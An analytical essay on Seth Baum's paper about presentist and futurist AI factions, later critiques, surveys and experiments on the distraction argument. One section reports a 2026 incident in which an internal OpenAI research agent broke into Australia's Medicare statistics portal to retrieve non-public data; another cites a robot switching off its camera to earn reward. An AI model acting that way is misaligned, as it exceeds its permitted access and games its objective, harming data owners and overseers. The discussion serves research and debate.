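# Seth Baum's 2018 paper on the split between near-term and long-term AI factions, and what became of the split

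## The two factions Baum described

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is a short paper by Seth Baum about a dispute among experts on artificial intelligence (AI). The near-term faction wanted attention to go to existing AI and the problems it was causing, while the long-term faction wanted it to go to machines that might one day outthink people. Baum thought the dispute wasted effort and that the two factions could work together on AI's effects on society. He had trained in engineering and then geography, with a doctorate on the economics of climate change. In 2011 he and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a nonprofit think tank that studies events that could damage or destroy civilisation worldwide.

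The year on the paper is a little misleading. Baum (2016) first set out the idea in a column for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 6 October 2016. The journal AI & Society put the paper online in June 2017, in its "Open Forum" category, and printed it in November 2018. Baum was therefore diagnosing the dispute as it stood between about 2014 and 2017, years before ChatGPT. (The DOI on the journal's page ends in 0734-3. Baum's preprint carries a different one, ending in 0760-1, which is a mistake.)

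### Two claims that can both be true

Baum described two factions: presentists, whose core claim is "Attention should go to existing and near-term AI," and futurists, whose core claim is "Attention should go to the potential for radically transformative long-term AI." He added that this was a generalisation, since some experts hold both claims and a few may hold neither.

The caveat is short but important. The two sentences don't contradict each other. They conflict in practice only if attention is scarce, so that a conference or a grant for one topic takes attention from the other, and the people Baum quotes mostly assumed that it does.

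In a plain-language summary, Baum described near-term AI as AI that already exists or that people could build within a few years, and long-term AI as mainly AI that might equal or exceed human cognition. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes tighter definitions from his later work: near-term AI exists or has "a clear path to being built and deployed", while long-term AI has "at least human-level general intelligence". These definitions awkwardly use different criteria, closeness to deployment for near-term AI and ability for long-term AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) tried to fix this problem in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* by separating four dimensions.

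The dispute also involves the terms "superintelligence" and "existential risk". Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book popularized the term, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Baum's institute prefers the term "global catastrophic risk", but Baum (2015) told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that he meant catastrophes capable of major permanent harm, which is close to the definition of existential risk.

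### How the factions formed

Baum traces the futurists to the first decades of AI research, when pioneers such as Marvin Minsky and the mathematician I.J. Good expected machines to reach human-level thinking soon. Good warned that a machine able to improve itself would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intellect far behind. Such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good also wanted to build one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) began from the view that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Baum's futurist faction still contains both the desire to build such a machine and the worry about controlling it.

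The early predictions failed, and the field entered a slump known as the AI winter. Baum traces the presentist faction to this period. Most researchers gave up on general intelligence and built narrow systems for single domains, and "mainstream" AI came to mean building such systems and disavowing the grand forecasts. A minority kept working on general intelligence, and a few writers, notably Ray Kurzweil, kept promoting the long-term vision to the public.

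Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, then began to work well enough for medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. That gave people more present-day AI to worry about and made the old forecasts look less silly. Around the same time, Bostrom argued soberly in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a superintelligent machine could lead to catastrophe, and Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking voiced similar fears in public. Baum sees the presentist reaction of the next few years as a backlash against this burst of attention.

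### The quarrels of 2014 to 2017

Baum's main example is the New York Times op-ed *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, which Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, published in June 2016. Crawford called worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", and pointed to the sexism and racism being built into the algorithms that categorise people and choose their advertisements. That October, she and the legal scholar Ryan Calo made the same complaint to scientists in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016), arguing that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of deployed systems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk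 takes talent, money and attention away from harms that AI already causes.

Baum reproduces the opening of the op-ed but leaves out Crawford's explanation of where the worry comes from. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", for whom an "artificially intelligent apex predator" was perhaps the biggest threat, while people who faced marginalisation or bias were already under threat. Her argument is about whose risks set the agenda, which Baum's account of the factions' motives does not address.

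Garling (2015), in *Why 'Deep Learning' Is a Mandate for Humans, Not Just Machines*, asked Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, for the most valid reason to worry about destructive AI. Ng replied that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Baum first interprets this as a claim that future AI is as unimportant as Martian overpopulation, which isn't quite what Ng said. Ng allowed that a computer might turn evil hundreds of years from now, but asked "how can we productively worry about this problem now?" A few pages later, Baum represents the point more faithfully when he cites Ng's remark that "the future is so uncertain".

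Ng was also concerned about what AI would do to people. At a San Francisco conference in early 2015, he too called talk of superintelligence a distraction from serious issues, according to *AI Won't End the World, But It Might Take Your Job* (2015), which summarized his view as being more worried about robot truck drivers than the Terminator. A year later, he predicted that AI would replace jobs within a couple of years, Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. He suggested a basic income or, since he doubted the United States was ready for one, paying people to study. He did not object to others forming committees on killer robots, as long as he did not have to serve on one.

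The most substantive exchange ran in MIT Technology Review in the autumn of 2016. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, had arranged a one-question poll asking fellows of the field's main American association when we will achieve superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of the 193 fellows answered, of whom none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that the experts saw no threat to humanity.

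The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had taken the poll himself and chosen "more than 25 years", but he did see a threat. The poll had not asked about threats. Bostrom had put that question to the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, one should also ignore climate change. In a short response, Etzioni held to his general position but apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

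The two sides differed surprisingly little about dates. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) put human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to, but still argued for starting research on the grounds that preparation would itself take several decades. Etzioni and his critics disagreed mainly about whether work done today can help with a danger more than 25 years away. The climate comparison is a good answer to Etzioni but a weaker one to Ng, because climate scientists know the mechanism of climate change and its main remedy, while Ng complained that nobody yet knew what technology the dangerous machine would run on.

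Baum thought the same pattern appeared outside AI. He cites Cynthia Selin's 2007 study of nanotechnology, where a "mainstream" majority pressed for attention and funding for existing and near-term work at the expense of long-term, transformative possibilities. He also mentions that, on one explanation, climate change gets low priority because most of the harm falls in the future.

### What moved each side

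Baum distinguishes two kinds of futurist. The first wants to build general intelligence because it is "the grand dream of artificial intelligence", a phrase he takes from Shane Legg's 2008 thesis. These researchers accept that their work may have little practical use for a long time. Many of them also hold what Ben Goertzel calls the core hypothesis of the field, that creating broad, human-level intelligence is a different kind of task from creating narrow systems. If so, improving narrow AI will not be enough to produce general AI, and somebody has to work on general AI directly.

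The second kind comes to AI through ethics. It holds that all human lives count equally, arguably including future lives, which could vastly outnumber present ones. Actions that change the long-run course of civilisation therefore matter most, so AI that could take over the world is a concern even if it is improbable and centuries off. Baum points out that, for this faction, long-term AI competes for attention with nuclear war and global warming rather than with near-term AI. He thinks this explains why the faction draws philosophers and cosmologists, and why its organisations have names like the Future of Humanity Institute.

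The futurists' argument depends on whether work done now can lower the probability of catastrophe, as well as on there being "some nonzero probability" of one, which is the only condition Baum states. If N future lives are at stake and the work lowers the probability of losing them by Δp, the expected gain is N × Δp. Futurists stress that N is enormous. Ng's objection concerns Δp, since work in 2015 might do nothing to change the probability of catastrophe, however high it is. A futurist can reply that with N so large even a tiny Δp is enough, but then the argument depends on the value of Δp, which nobody had a way to estimate.

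Presentists, too, come in two kinds. Most are researchers who like problems they can test. Work on long-term AI is speculative, which puts it outside normal science, and it carries a professional stigma. Baum quotes the AI historian Nils Nilsson on colleagues' fear that they would "risk losing our respectability". Memories of the AI winter, when hype had led to disillusionment, also meant that even mentioning superintelligence could cause resentment. Many of these researchers regard social consequences as someone else's job. Baum compares this to how scientists treat the US National Science Foundation's two criteria for grants, tending to take intellectual merit more seriously than broader impacts. The other presentists do care about social effects, but they start with how current AI affects people, whether through biased sentencing tools, military robots or lost jobs. The public and politicians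 also care mostly about near-term issues, so they are receptive to this group's concerns.

Each faction therefore includes some people interested in the machines and others interested in society. To resolve the split, Baum proposed dividing the field between these two groups instead, which he called intellectualists and societalists.

Crawford had written about software that US courts used to assess defendants and that led to harsher treatment of African-Americans. Baum says a strict long-termist may set this issue aside because it probably affects the far future much less than transformative AI does. Most provocatively, he finds it ironic that the same principle of equality motivates both the opposition to racial bias and the neglect of it.

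The irony is real, but it depends on using "equal" in two senses. The long-termist gives every life equal weight and adds them up, so a large enough number of future people will outweigh any injustice to present ones. Someone who objects to a biased sentencing tool usually means that a court owes equal treatment to the person in front of it, however many people may live in the future. Baum also says only that racial bias in AI might have little long-run effect, and he offers no evidence that it does.

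### What the account rests on

Baum writes that he based his descriptions on "readings from, observations of, and interactions with the two factions". He ran no survey and reports no systematic interviews. He calls Crawford's passage "representative" but doesn't say of what sample. He cites Bostrom and Goertzel, both futurists, for the claim that most AI researchers worked on narrow, near-term systems. The claim is probably true, but it comes from one faction describing the other.

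Baum's own interests were futurist, though he thought the presentists had the better audience. The paper disclaims advocacy for either faction, but Baum (2026) dates his research on AI takeover to 2011, and in May 2018 he published an op-ed with Project Syndicate titled "Preventing an AI Apocalypse".

Other evidence also suggests that the group holding both claims was larger than his caveat implies. Wired interviewed some of the researchers who had attended a closed retreat on AI and ethics in Puerto Rico and found a consensus that short-term and long-term problems both deserved concern, though the long-term ones were getting all the press. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, an essay listing prominent scientists who took extreme risk from superintelligence seriously, shows at least that the split was not between AI researchers and outsiders. Neither this evidence nor Baum's paper establishes how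 many experts were in either faction or in neither.

### Why the later labels do not fit

Readers now tend to take "presentist" to mean "AI ethics" and "futurist" to mean "AI safety". The AI ethics research community focuses on fairness, accountability and the harms of deployed systems, while the AI safety community focuses on keeping increasingly capable AI under control and avoiding catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller trace the safety community to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the ethics community to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Baum sorted people by the kind of AI they thought deserved attention, rather than by these intellectual origins.

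The two later labels, AI ethics and AI safety, cover roughly the socially concerned wing of each of Baum's factions and leave out the builders, who on his account made up most of the field. Crawford and Ng are both presentists, but Ng was an executive building speech and image recognition and was not part of AI ethics. He said in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that he was "wildly optimistic" about a society full of machine intelligence. Similarly, a programmer who wants to create general intelligence for the joy of it is a futurist, but may be exactly the person AI safety researchers worry about.

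The translation also brings back the word "near-term", which fits AI ethics poorly. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which treats the two-camp picture as a caricature, objects that bias, inequality and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and that the label can make people who work on them sound short-sighted. Most of the evidence since 2018 is about how AI ethics and AI safety researchers get along, so it bears on Baum's factions only indirectly.

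## The realignment Baum proposed, and its three shared tasks

Baum did not ask presentists and futurists to agree on which problems matter most. His case for regrouping them as societalists and intellectualists has four steps:

1. Both factions contain people who care about AI's effects on society.
2. The divide that matters is between those people and the people who want to develop AI for its own sake.
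3. Some actions improve the effects of near-term and long-term AI at the same time.
4. Arguing over which effects deserve priority therefore wastes effort that could go into those actions.

Each of Baum's new factions has a core claim. Intellectualists hold that "AI should be developed for its own sake, i.e. for its intellectual merit," while societalists hold that "AI should be developed for its impacts for society." A societalist can still do intellectually ambitious research. Societalists will still disagree about which effects to work on, but Baum regards this as ordinary politics, where people look for shared interests and make trades. He thinks the societalist claim is easy to defend, because AI researchers have the same duty to help society as anyone else. In a footnote, he concedes that not everyone accepts such a duty and leaves the fuller defence for elsewhere.

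To show what the realignment would change, Baum rewrites a passage he had quoted from Crawford's op-ed as typical of the dispute. In his version, prominent voices in the tech world celebrate AI as "a triumph of science and technology" instead of warning about superintelligence, and this "intellectual triumphalism" becomes the distraction. Baum keeps inequality at work, at home and in the courts as a real problem, and adds the safety of medical products and self-driving cars, the ethics of military AI and, further off, "some chance" of an existential threat.

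Crawford might not have endorsed Baum's version. It drops her sentence about sexism and racism in machine-learning algorithms and includes the danger she called a distraction among the problems that deserve attention. She had named Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom, whereas Baum names no triumphalists. He also keeps the distraction argument but directs it at a different group. He therefore still assumes that attention is scarce, but he doesn't apply that assumption to rival concerns among societalists.

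The weakest step is from the third premise to the conclusion, because "some actions" may not settle how the money should be spent. Suppose each faction has one grant to give. A shared project is worth *s* to both factions, while a specialised project is worth *p* to the faction that funds it and nothing to the other. If both fund shared projects, each gets 2*s*. If both specialise, each gets *p*. When *p* is below *s*, each faction should fund a shared project whatever the other does. When *p* is between *s* and 2*s*, both do better by sharing, but each is tempted to specialise and let the other pay for the shared work, so they need an agreement and some trust. When *p* is above 2*s*, both should specialise.

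Baum means his three tasks to be ones that "require no compromise or other sacrifice". He doesn't estimate how much of the useful work meets that condition, and people still have to argue about priorities for the rest.

### Social norms

The first task is to get more AI researchers to care about the social effects of their work. Baum thinks persuading a community is more efficient than persuading its members one at a time, so he wants to make this concern normal among researchers. He cites Stuart Russell, who had called on the field to stop building "pure intelligence for its own sake" and to make concern for consequences part of "how practitioners define what they do".

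Baum would start with near-term issues, such as discrimination, military robots and the safety of medical AI. Researchers already work on near-term systems, and people can see that these issues matter without believing a forecast. He says starting there would also help with long-term AI in two ways.

The first is that norms last. Today's long-term AI may one day be near-term AI, and researchers who are by then used to asking about social effects will ask about its effects too. Baum compares this with norms against slavery, racism and sexism, which have lasted, and with the norm in favour of interdisciplinary research, which has gradually advanced. But these norms all succeeded, so they are little evidence of how often new norms do. AI research provides a less encouraging example. Its taboo on talking about human-level machines weakened quickly once deep learning began to work, which suggests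 that commercial and technical success can change the field's norms rather fast.

The second mechanism is ethical reflection. People who consider whom their work affects may begin to consider future generations, as many futurists did. Baum claims only that "some portion" of near-term societalists would do the same. Reflection could also lead people to conclude that they owe more to those already alive.

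Both mechanisms also depend on the assumption that researchers who try to improve AI's social effects usually succeed, which Baum calls reasonable. But concern for society can lead a researcher to speed up a dangerous project, as it led I.J. Good to want an ultraintelligent machine built early.

### Technical research

The second task is research that makes any AI system safer, whether near-term or long-term. Baum's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, which describes ways AI systems can cause harm their designers did not intend. In one example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room. In another, a robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess switches off its camera. A household robot could soon behave in these ways, and a far more capable machine with a badly chosen goal could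 do something similar on a larger scale.

Amodei said in an interview that the problems were relevant to both kinds of AI, which made the distinction unnecessary, and that people from both factions had praised the paper. Baum, who took part in the same interview, relies on it for this evidence. But praise from both factions doesn't show that both are working on the problems. Also, the paper is about accidents, while some of the harms that worry presentists occur when a system does what its owner wants, such as when a military robot hits its intended target.

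### Policy

For the third task, Baum accepts that politicians mostly care about near-term issues. He thinks laws and institutions made for those issues can still help later, partly because near-term issues lead people to build expertise. The question of who is liable for a self-driving car, for example, had already led legal scholars to learn how the technology works. Near-term issues also create demand for people with AI training in government. Baum cites temporary fellowships run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the engineers' association IEEE-USA as models, and wants permanent posts as well. Industry pays much better, so the third task depends partly on the first, because he hopes strong societalist norms would persuade some experts to take the lower salary.

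Some policies could also outlast the technology they were written for. Baum suggests setting up institutions to govern AI and writing rules in general terms, an idea he takes from the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses. His sample rule is "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society".

The institutions are a better idea than the sample rule. An agency that has learned to inspect hiring software will have staff, legal powers and some experience when a more dangerous system arrives, even if it needs new tests. The sample rule would last because it is so general, but it would give little help to a regulator choosing between a design that is less biased and one that is easier to shut down. The regulator would still have to work out which is more beneficial to society, and that would reopen the dispute Baum wanted to leave behind.

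### Does one side's advocacy hurt the other?

Baum says that presentists and futurists can both benefit from each other's advocacy. The distraction argument, by contrast, is that futurists' advocacy draws attention away from the immediate harms that concern presentists. Hoes and Gilardi tested one version of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants.

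The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts, one group about AI as an existential threat, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

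Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms. The effects on those ratings were as follows, with p-values adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

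| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
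| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, including the only one that is clearly significant after adjustment. The exception, a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. These results are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or job losses. The title is a little stronger than the results, since Hoes and Gilardi conclude in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

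The design also leaves out the part of the distraction argument that involves scarcity. Crawford's complaint was about millions of dollars and many conferences. Participants could rate every danger ten out of ten, but a foundation has to divide a limited budget among its applicants. The control group read nothing, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may take the place of one about a sentencing tool. If a legislature uses its only hearing of the month on superintelligence, it can't use it on deepfakes, however worried voters remain about them. Finding out whether this happens would require tracing grants, hiring and committee time, and working out where they would have gone otherwise.

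The result supports about half of Baum's premise. It suggests that futurist publicity does presentists little harm with the public, and the first experiment hints at a small benefit. The article reports no estimates of whether publicity about immediate harms raises or lowers concern about existential ones.

### Leading with near-term harms

Baum advises emphasising near-term issues because more people are ready to listen. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give similar advice to people who campaign on AI risk, and they tested it on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one that would do most to make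 them act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one that would do least.

Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The four authors work in advocacy and policy. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and the others are at the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They wrote the messages themselves and already believed that talk of extinction puts people off. The ranking may still be right, but three messages are a small sample of what one could say about extinction. On mental health, one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the whole theme. The method also ranks messages only against one another, so it doesn't show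 how many people any message would persuade or move to act. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

The results support Baum less than they first appear to. Inequality is a near-term issue, and the first one he suggests raising, yet respondents tended to pick it among the least persuasive themes, and weapons of mass destruction did better. Being near-term was evidently not enough to make a theme persuasive. Jobs and children may have done best because people could picture the harm happening to their own families. Baum was also writing mainly about how to persuade AI researchers and policymakers, whom the test did not cover.

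Someone who has spent years working on biased sentencing tools could also fairly object, on moral grounds, that this advice uses present victims to recruit for another cause. Both of Baum's mechanisms for social norms move people from near-term concerns towards long-term ones, and he describes none that works in the other direction. Trippenbach and colleagues, who say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, are more explicit. They hope that anger over chatbots and teenage suicides will produce safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe.

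Baum's answer is that both factions grow. The near-term faction grows first, because near-term issues attract researchers who would otherwise have ignored social effects, and some of them later take up long-term concerns. This is a fair reply as far as numbers go, provided fewer researchers leave near-term work than join it. Suppose 100 researchers work on near-term harms and a campaign brings in 50 more. If a fifth of the 150 later move to long-term work, 120 remain and the near-term cause has gained, but if two-fifths move, 90 remain and it has lost. Researchers can care about both, but their working hours are limited.

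Numbers don't fully resolve the complaint about motive, either. A futurist who supports work on bias only because it attracts recruits has no reason to continue if it stops attracting them. Baum at least made the case openly, in a paper addressed to both sides. Trippenbach and colleagues also concede that their plan could stall at shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots. Those might help some children but do nothing to prevent catastrophe, in which case the futurists would be the ones who lost out.

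### Profit and state power

Baum's two new factions don't obviously include companies that build AI to make money or governments that want it in order to stay ahead of a rival. Schneier and Sanders (2023) included both in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. Their "doomsayers" fear that AI will destroy humanity, and their "reformers" want to deal with the harms it is already causing. The "warriors" talk about national security and competition with China, some out of genuine concern and others for the money.

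In this account the dispute is about control, resources and who should answer for the results. Schneier and Sanders note that heads of leading AI companies were asking for regulation that would supposedly protect the public from criminals and terrorists. Complying would be expensive, which would help large companies and hurt start-ups. Schneier and Sanders instead propose stricter limits on corporate power and a publicly run AI project to compete with the private ones. Their map is partisan, as the word "doomsayers" suggests. They side with the reformers and don't count how many people belong to each group. But they identify a gap in Baum's scheme. An executive who says that AI will cure diseases is a societalist by Baum's definition, whatever the company does to its competitors, and so is a general who thinks that society is safer if his country develops the technology first.

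In November 2017, five months after the reconciliation paper went online, Baum (2017) published data on the question in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, which identified 45 projects trying to build AI that can reason across many domains. The academic projects tended to say they wanted to advance knowledge, and the corporate ones that they wanted to benefit humanity. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the survey with a wider search in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and found 72 active projects. They sorted the projects' stated goals into six categories, including profit, and a project could fit more than one category.

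Of the 72 projects, 38 stated humanitarian goals and 26 stated intellectualist ones, so the two motives in Baum's scheme were by far the most common. Only three projects stated profit as a goal, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies, and 26 of those 45 said they wanted to benefit humanity. No project stated military advantage as a goal. Nine had military connections, mostly through research funding, and eight of those stated intellectualist goals.

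Fitzgerald and colleagues based these figures only on projects' explicit statements about themselves, and they warn that many more companies may be seeking profit than admit it. Three said outright that profit was not their goal. The survey also gives a one-person hobby project the same weight as DeepMind, and it leaves out most deep learning groups unless they said they were trying to build general AI.

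The survey offers some support for Baum's hope that projects with societalist aims take greater care. Of the 20 projects that professed purely humanitarian goals, 11 worked on safety or at least acknowledged the problem, compared with 4 of the 11 with purely intellectual goals. These numbers are small, and the other nine humanitarian projects showed no visible interest in whether their AI would be safe or dismissed the concern.

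By 2020 most corporate projects already talked like societalists, so persuading them to adopt the societalist claim would have changed little. This is a problem for a plan that begins with social norms, because the remaining task was to make companies act on the claim when doing so cost them money. GCRI's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, a summary Baum wrote for his institute's website, warns that the growing number of corporate projects might put profit ahead of safety and the public interest. It recommends attention to corporate governance and to the "political economy" of AI development, neither of which is among the three tasks in his reconciliation paper.

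## Whether time is what divides the two sides

Baum called the two factions "presentists" and "futurists", but much of what he reports about them has little to do with time. Many presentists worry about respectability and like problems they can test, while some futurists reason from the number of lives at stake. Later writers disagreed about how much of the dispute concerns time, so they proposed different remedies.

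Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) stayed closest to Baum, keeping the division into near-term and long-term issues but denying that the issues are separate. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page comment in Nature Machine Intelligence, they argue that long-termists should follow near-term work because the research directions, policies and collaborations formed now could affect what happens much later. Short-termists could use the long-termists' forecasting and contingency planning. Their remedy is for each side to take the other's work seriously, which doesn't require anyone to join a new faction.

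This repairs a weakness in Baum's plan, which describes how near-term concerns might lead people to long-term ones but not the reverse. Someone studying hiring software might well learn from a forecast of which jobs employers will automate next. But the exchange is uneven, because the long-termists get a chance to influence the outcome they care about, while the short-termists get advice. Closely connected issues can also compete for the same grant.

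### Four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone questioned the words themselves. They found that writers use "near-term" and "long-term" to mean four different things:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to study problems that people understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
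- **Extremity:** whether to study problems of every size or mainly the very large ones.

Each dimension is a spectrum, and a single author may switch from one dimension to another. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Baum's two core claims are consistent in this respect, since both concern capabilities.

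Capabilities and impacts both involve time, whereas certainty and extremity are closer to motives for choosing a topic. Plotting capabilities against impacts also reveals work that a division into two camps hides. Prunkl and Whittlestone place the research institute AI Now in the corner for immediate effects of current systems. They place Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, which studied the long-term effects of systems at many levels of ability, along the long-term edge. Their own research falls in a more neglected region, the medium- and long-term effects of systems that exist or soon will. For instance, an unfair algorithm in use today might make an inequality permanent.

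Prunkl and Whittlestone use the dispute between Etzioni and Bostrom to show how treating a disagreement as one about timing can obscure what it is about. Etzioni answered Bostrom with a poll on when superintelligence would arrive, but Bostrom's argument didn't depend on its arriving soon. They think the two men disagree about how important the risk is and whether anyone can usefully work on it today.

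That is a good reading of the dispute, but it doesn't come from the four dimensions. Extremity covers how bad an outcome could be, and certainty covers how well people understand it. Neither covers whether work done now would change the outcome, which was also the point of Ng's objection. Prunkl and Whittlestone partly make up for this by separately discussing underlying beliefs, including how fast AI will progress, whether we owe more to people alive today or to the worst off, and how far anyone can influence the future. The dimensions help describe what somebody works on, but these beliefs better explain why people disagree about it.

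They recommend that researchers say which sense of "near-term" they mean, state their assumptions and find out what the other side assumes. This takes little effort and would have cleared up the misunderstanding about dates between Etzioni and his critics, but the two sides would still have disagreed about what to work on.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in 2026 is a good test of the four dimensions. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was researching medical spending and lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it then retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI later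 told Services Australia, the agency responsible, that the model had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

The breach is near-term in capabilities, since the agent already existed. Its immediate impact was small, but the Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and a law can last for decades. The facts are fairly certain because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, but their implications for more capable agents are uncertain. The breach ranks low on extremity, even counting the three other government systems that Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported as potentially compromised.

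The breach therefore falls at or close to the near-term end of all four dimensions, yet it resembles a long-term worry. Futurists have long warned that a machine might pursue a harmless goal by harmful means. Here a system with a harmless research task met an obstacle and broke into a government computer. The four dimensions don't cover this similarity in mechanism.

People also disagree about how much a small failure of this kind tells us about a large one, and they could do so even if they agreed on timelines. Stix and Maas (2021) had already raised the issue in general terms in *Bridging the Gap*, asking whether the failures of present-day systems are small-scale demonstrations of problems that advanced AI may cause, or whether that stretches the evidence too far.

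A presentist can object to the incident without extrapolating to future AI, because it involved ordinary failures of accountability that would matter just as much if AI never improved again. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency took almost 36 hours to notice it. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

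### A medium term

Baum's later account still centred on time but added a third period. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), he proposed the medium-term AI hypothesis, which holds that there is an intermediate period in which AI and the issues it raises matter to both presentists and futurists. According to Baum, presentists tend to care about feasibility, certainty and urgency, while futurists tend to care about extreme capabilities and consequences. The medium term might have enough of what each group cares about to interest both.

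The period between near-term and long-term AI might instead interest neither side. Baum calls this possibility a "dead zone", a period "too opaque to merit presentist interest and too insignificant to merit futurist interest". Whether it occurs depends mostly on continuity. If today's techniques and social problems persist until human-level AI arrives, both sides have a reason to study the years in between. Baum's clearest example of this shared interest is autonomous weapons. Presentists ask whether such weapons can tell soldiers from civilians, which near-term AI could not do adequately but medium-term AI might. Futurists may care about the same weapons because they could feed an arms race towards far more powerful AI. But if general AI is 500 years away, presentists are unlikely to be interested in most of the intervening period.

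Baum examined four areas and found mixed support:

| Area | Result | Baum's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governance institutions | Strong support | Institutions last. The UN Security Council still has the permanent members it acquired after the Second World War. |
| Cooperation among AI developers | Unclear | Treaties are hard to agree, software is hard to control through ownership, and voluntary groups were still young. |
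| Companies | Open | It depends on whether research towards general AI makes money in the short run. |
| Militaries | Some support | They plan decades ahead and already paid some attention to general AI, but their part in building it was uncertain. |

Baum did not ask any presentists or futurists what they thought, although he says their actual opinions ultimately matter more than his reasoning about what they should think.

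The Medicare breach supports Baum's view. In 2020, an agent able to break into a government portal while researching something else would probably have counted as medium-term AI, and it gives both sides something to work on. But the medium term may be shrinking. Häggström (2024) observed in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that as late as 2021 forecasts tended to put the critical breakthrough decades away, but that they now often put it less than ten years away. He therefore proposed dropping the term "long-term".

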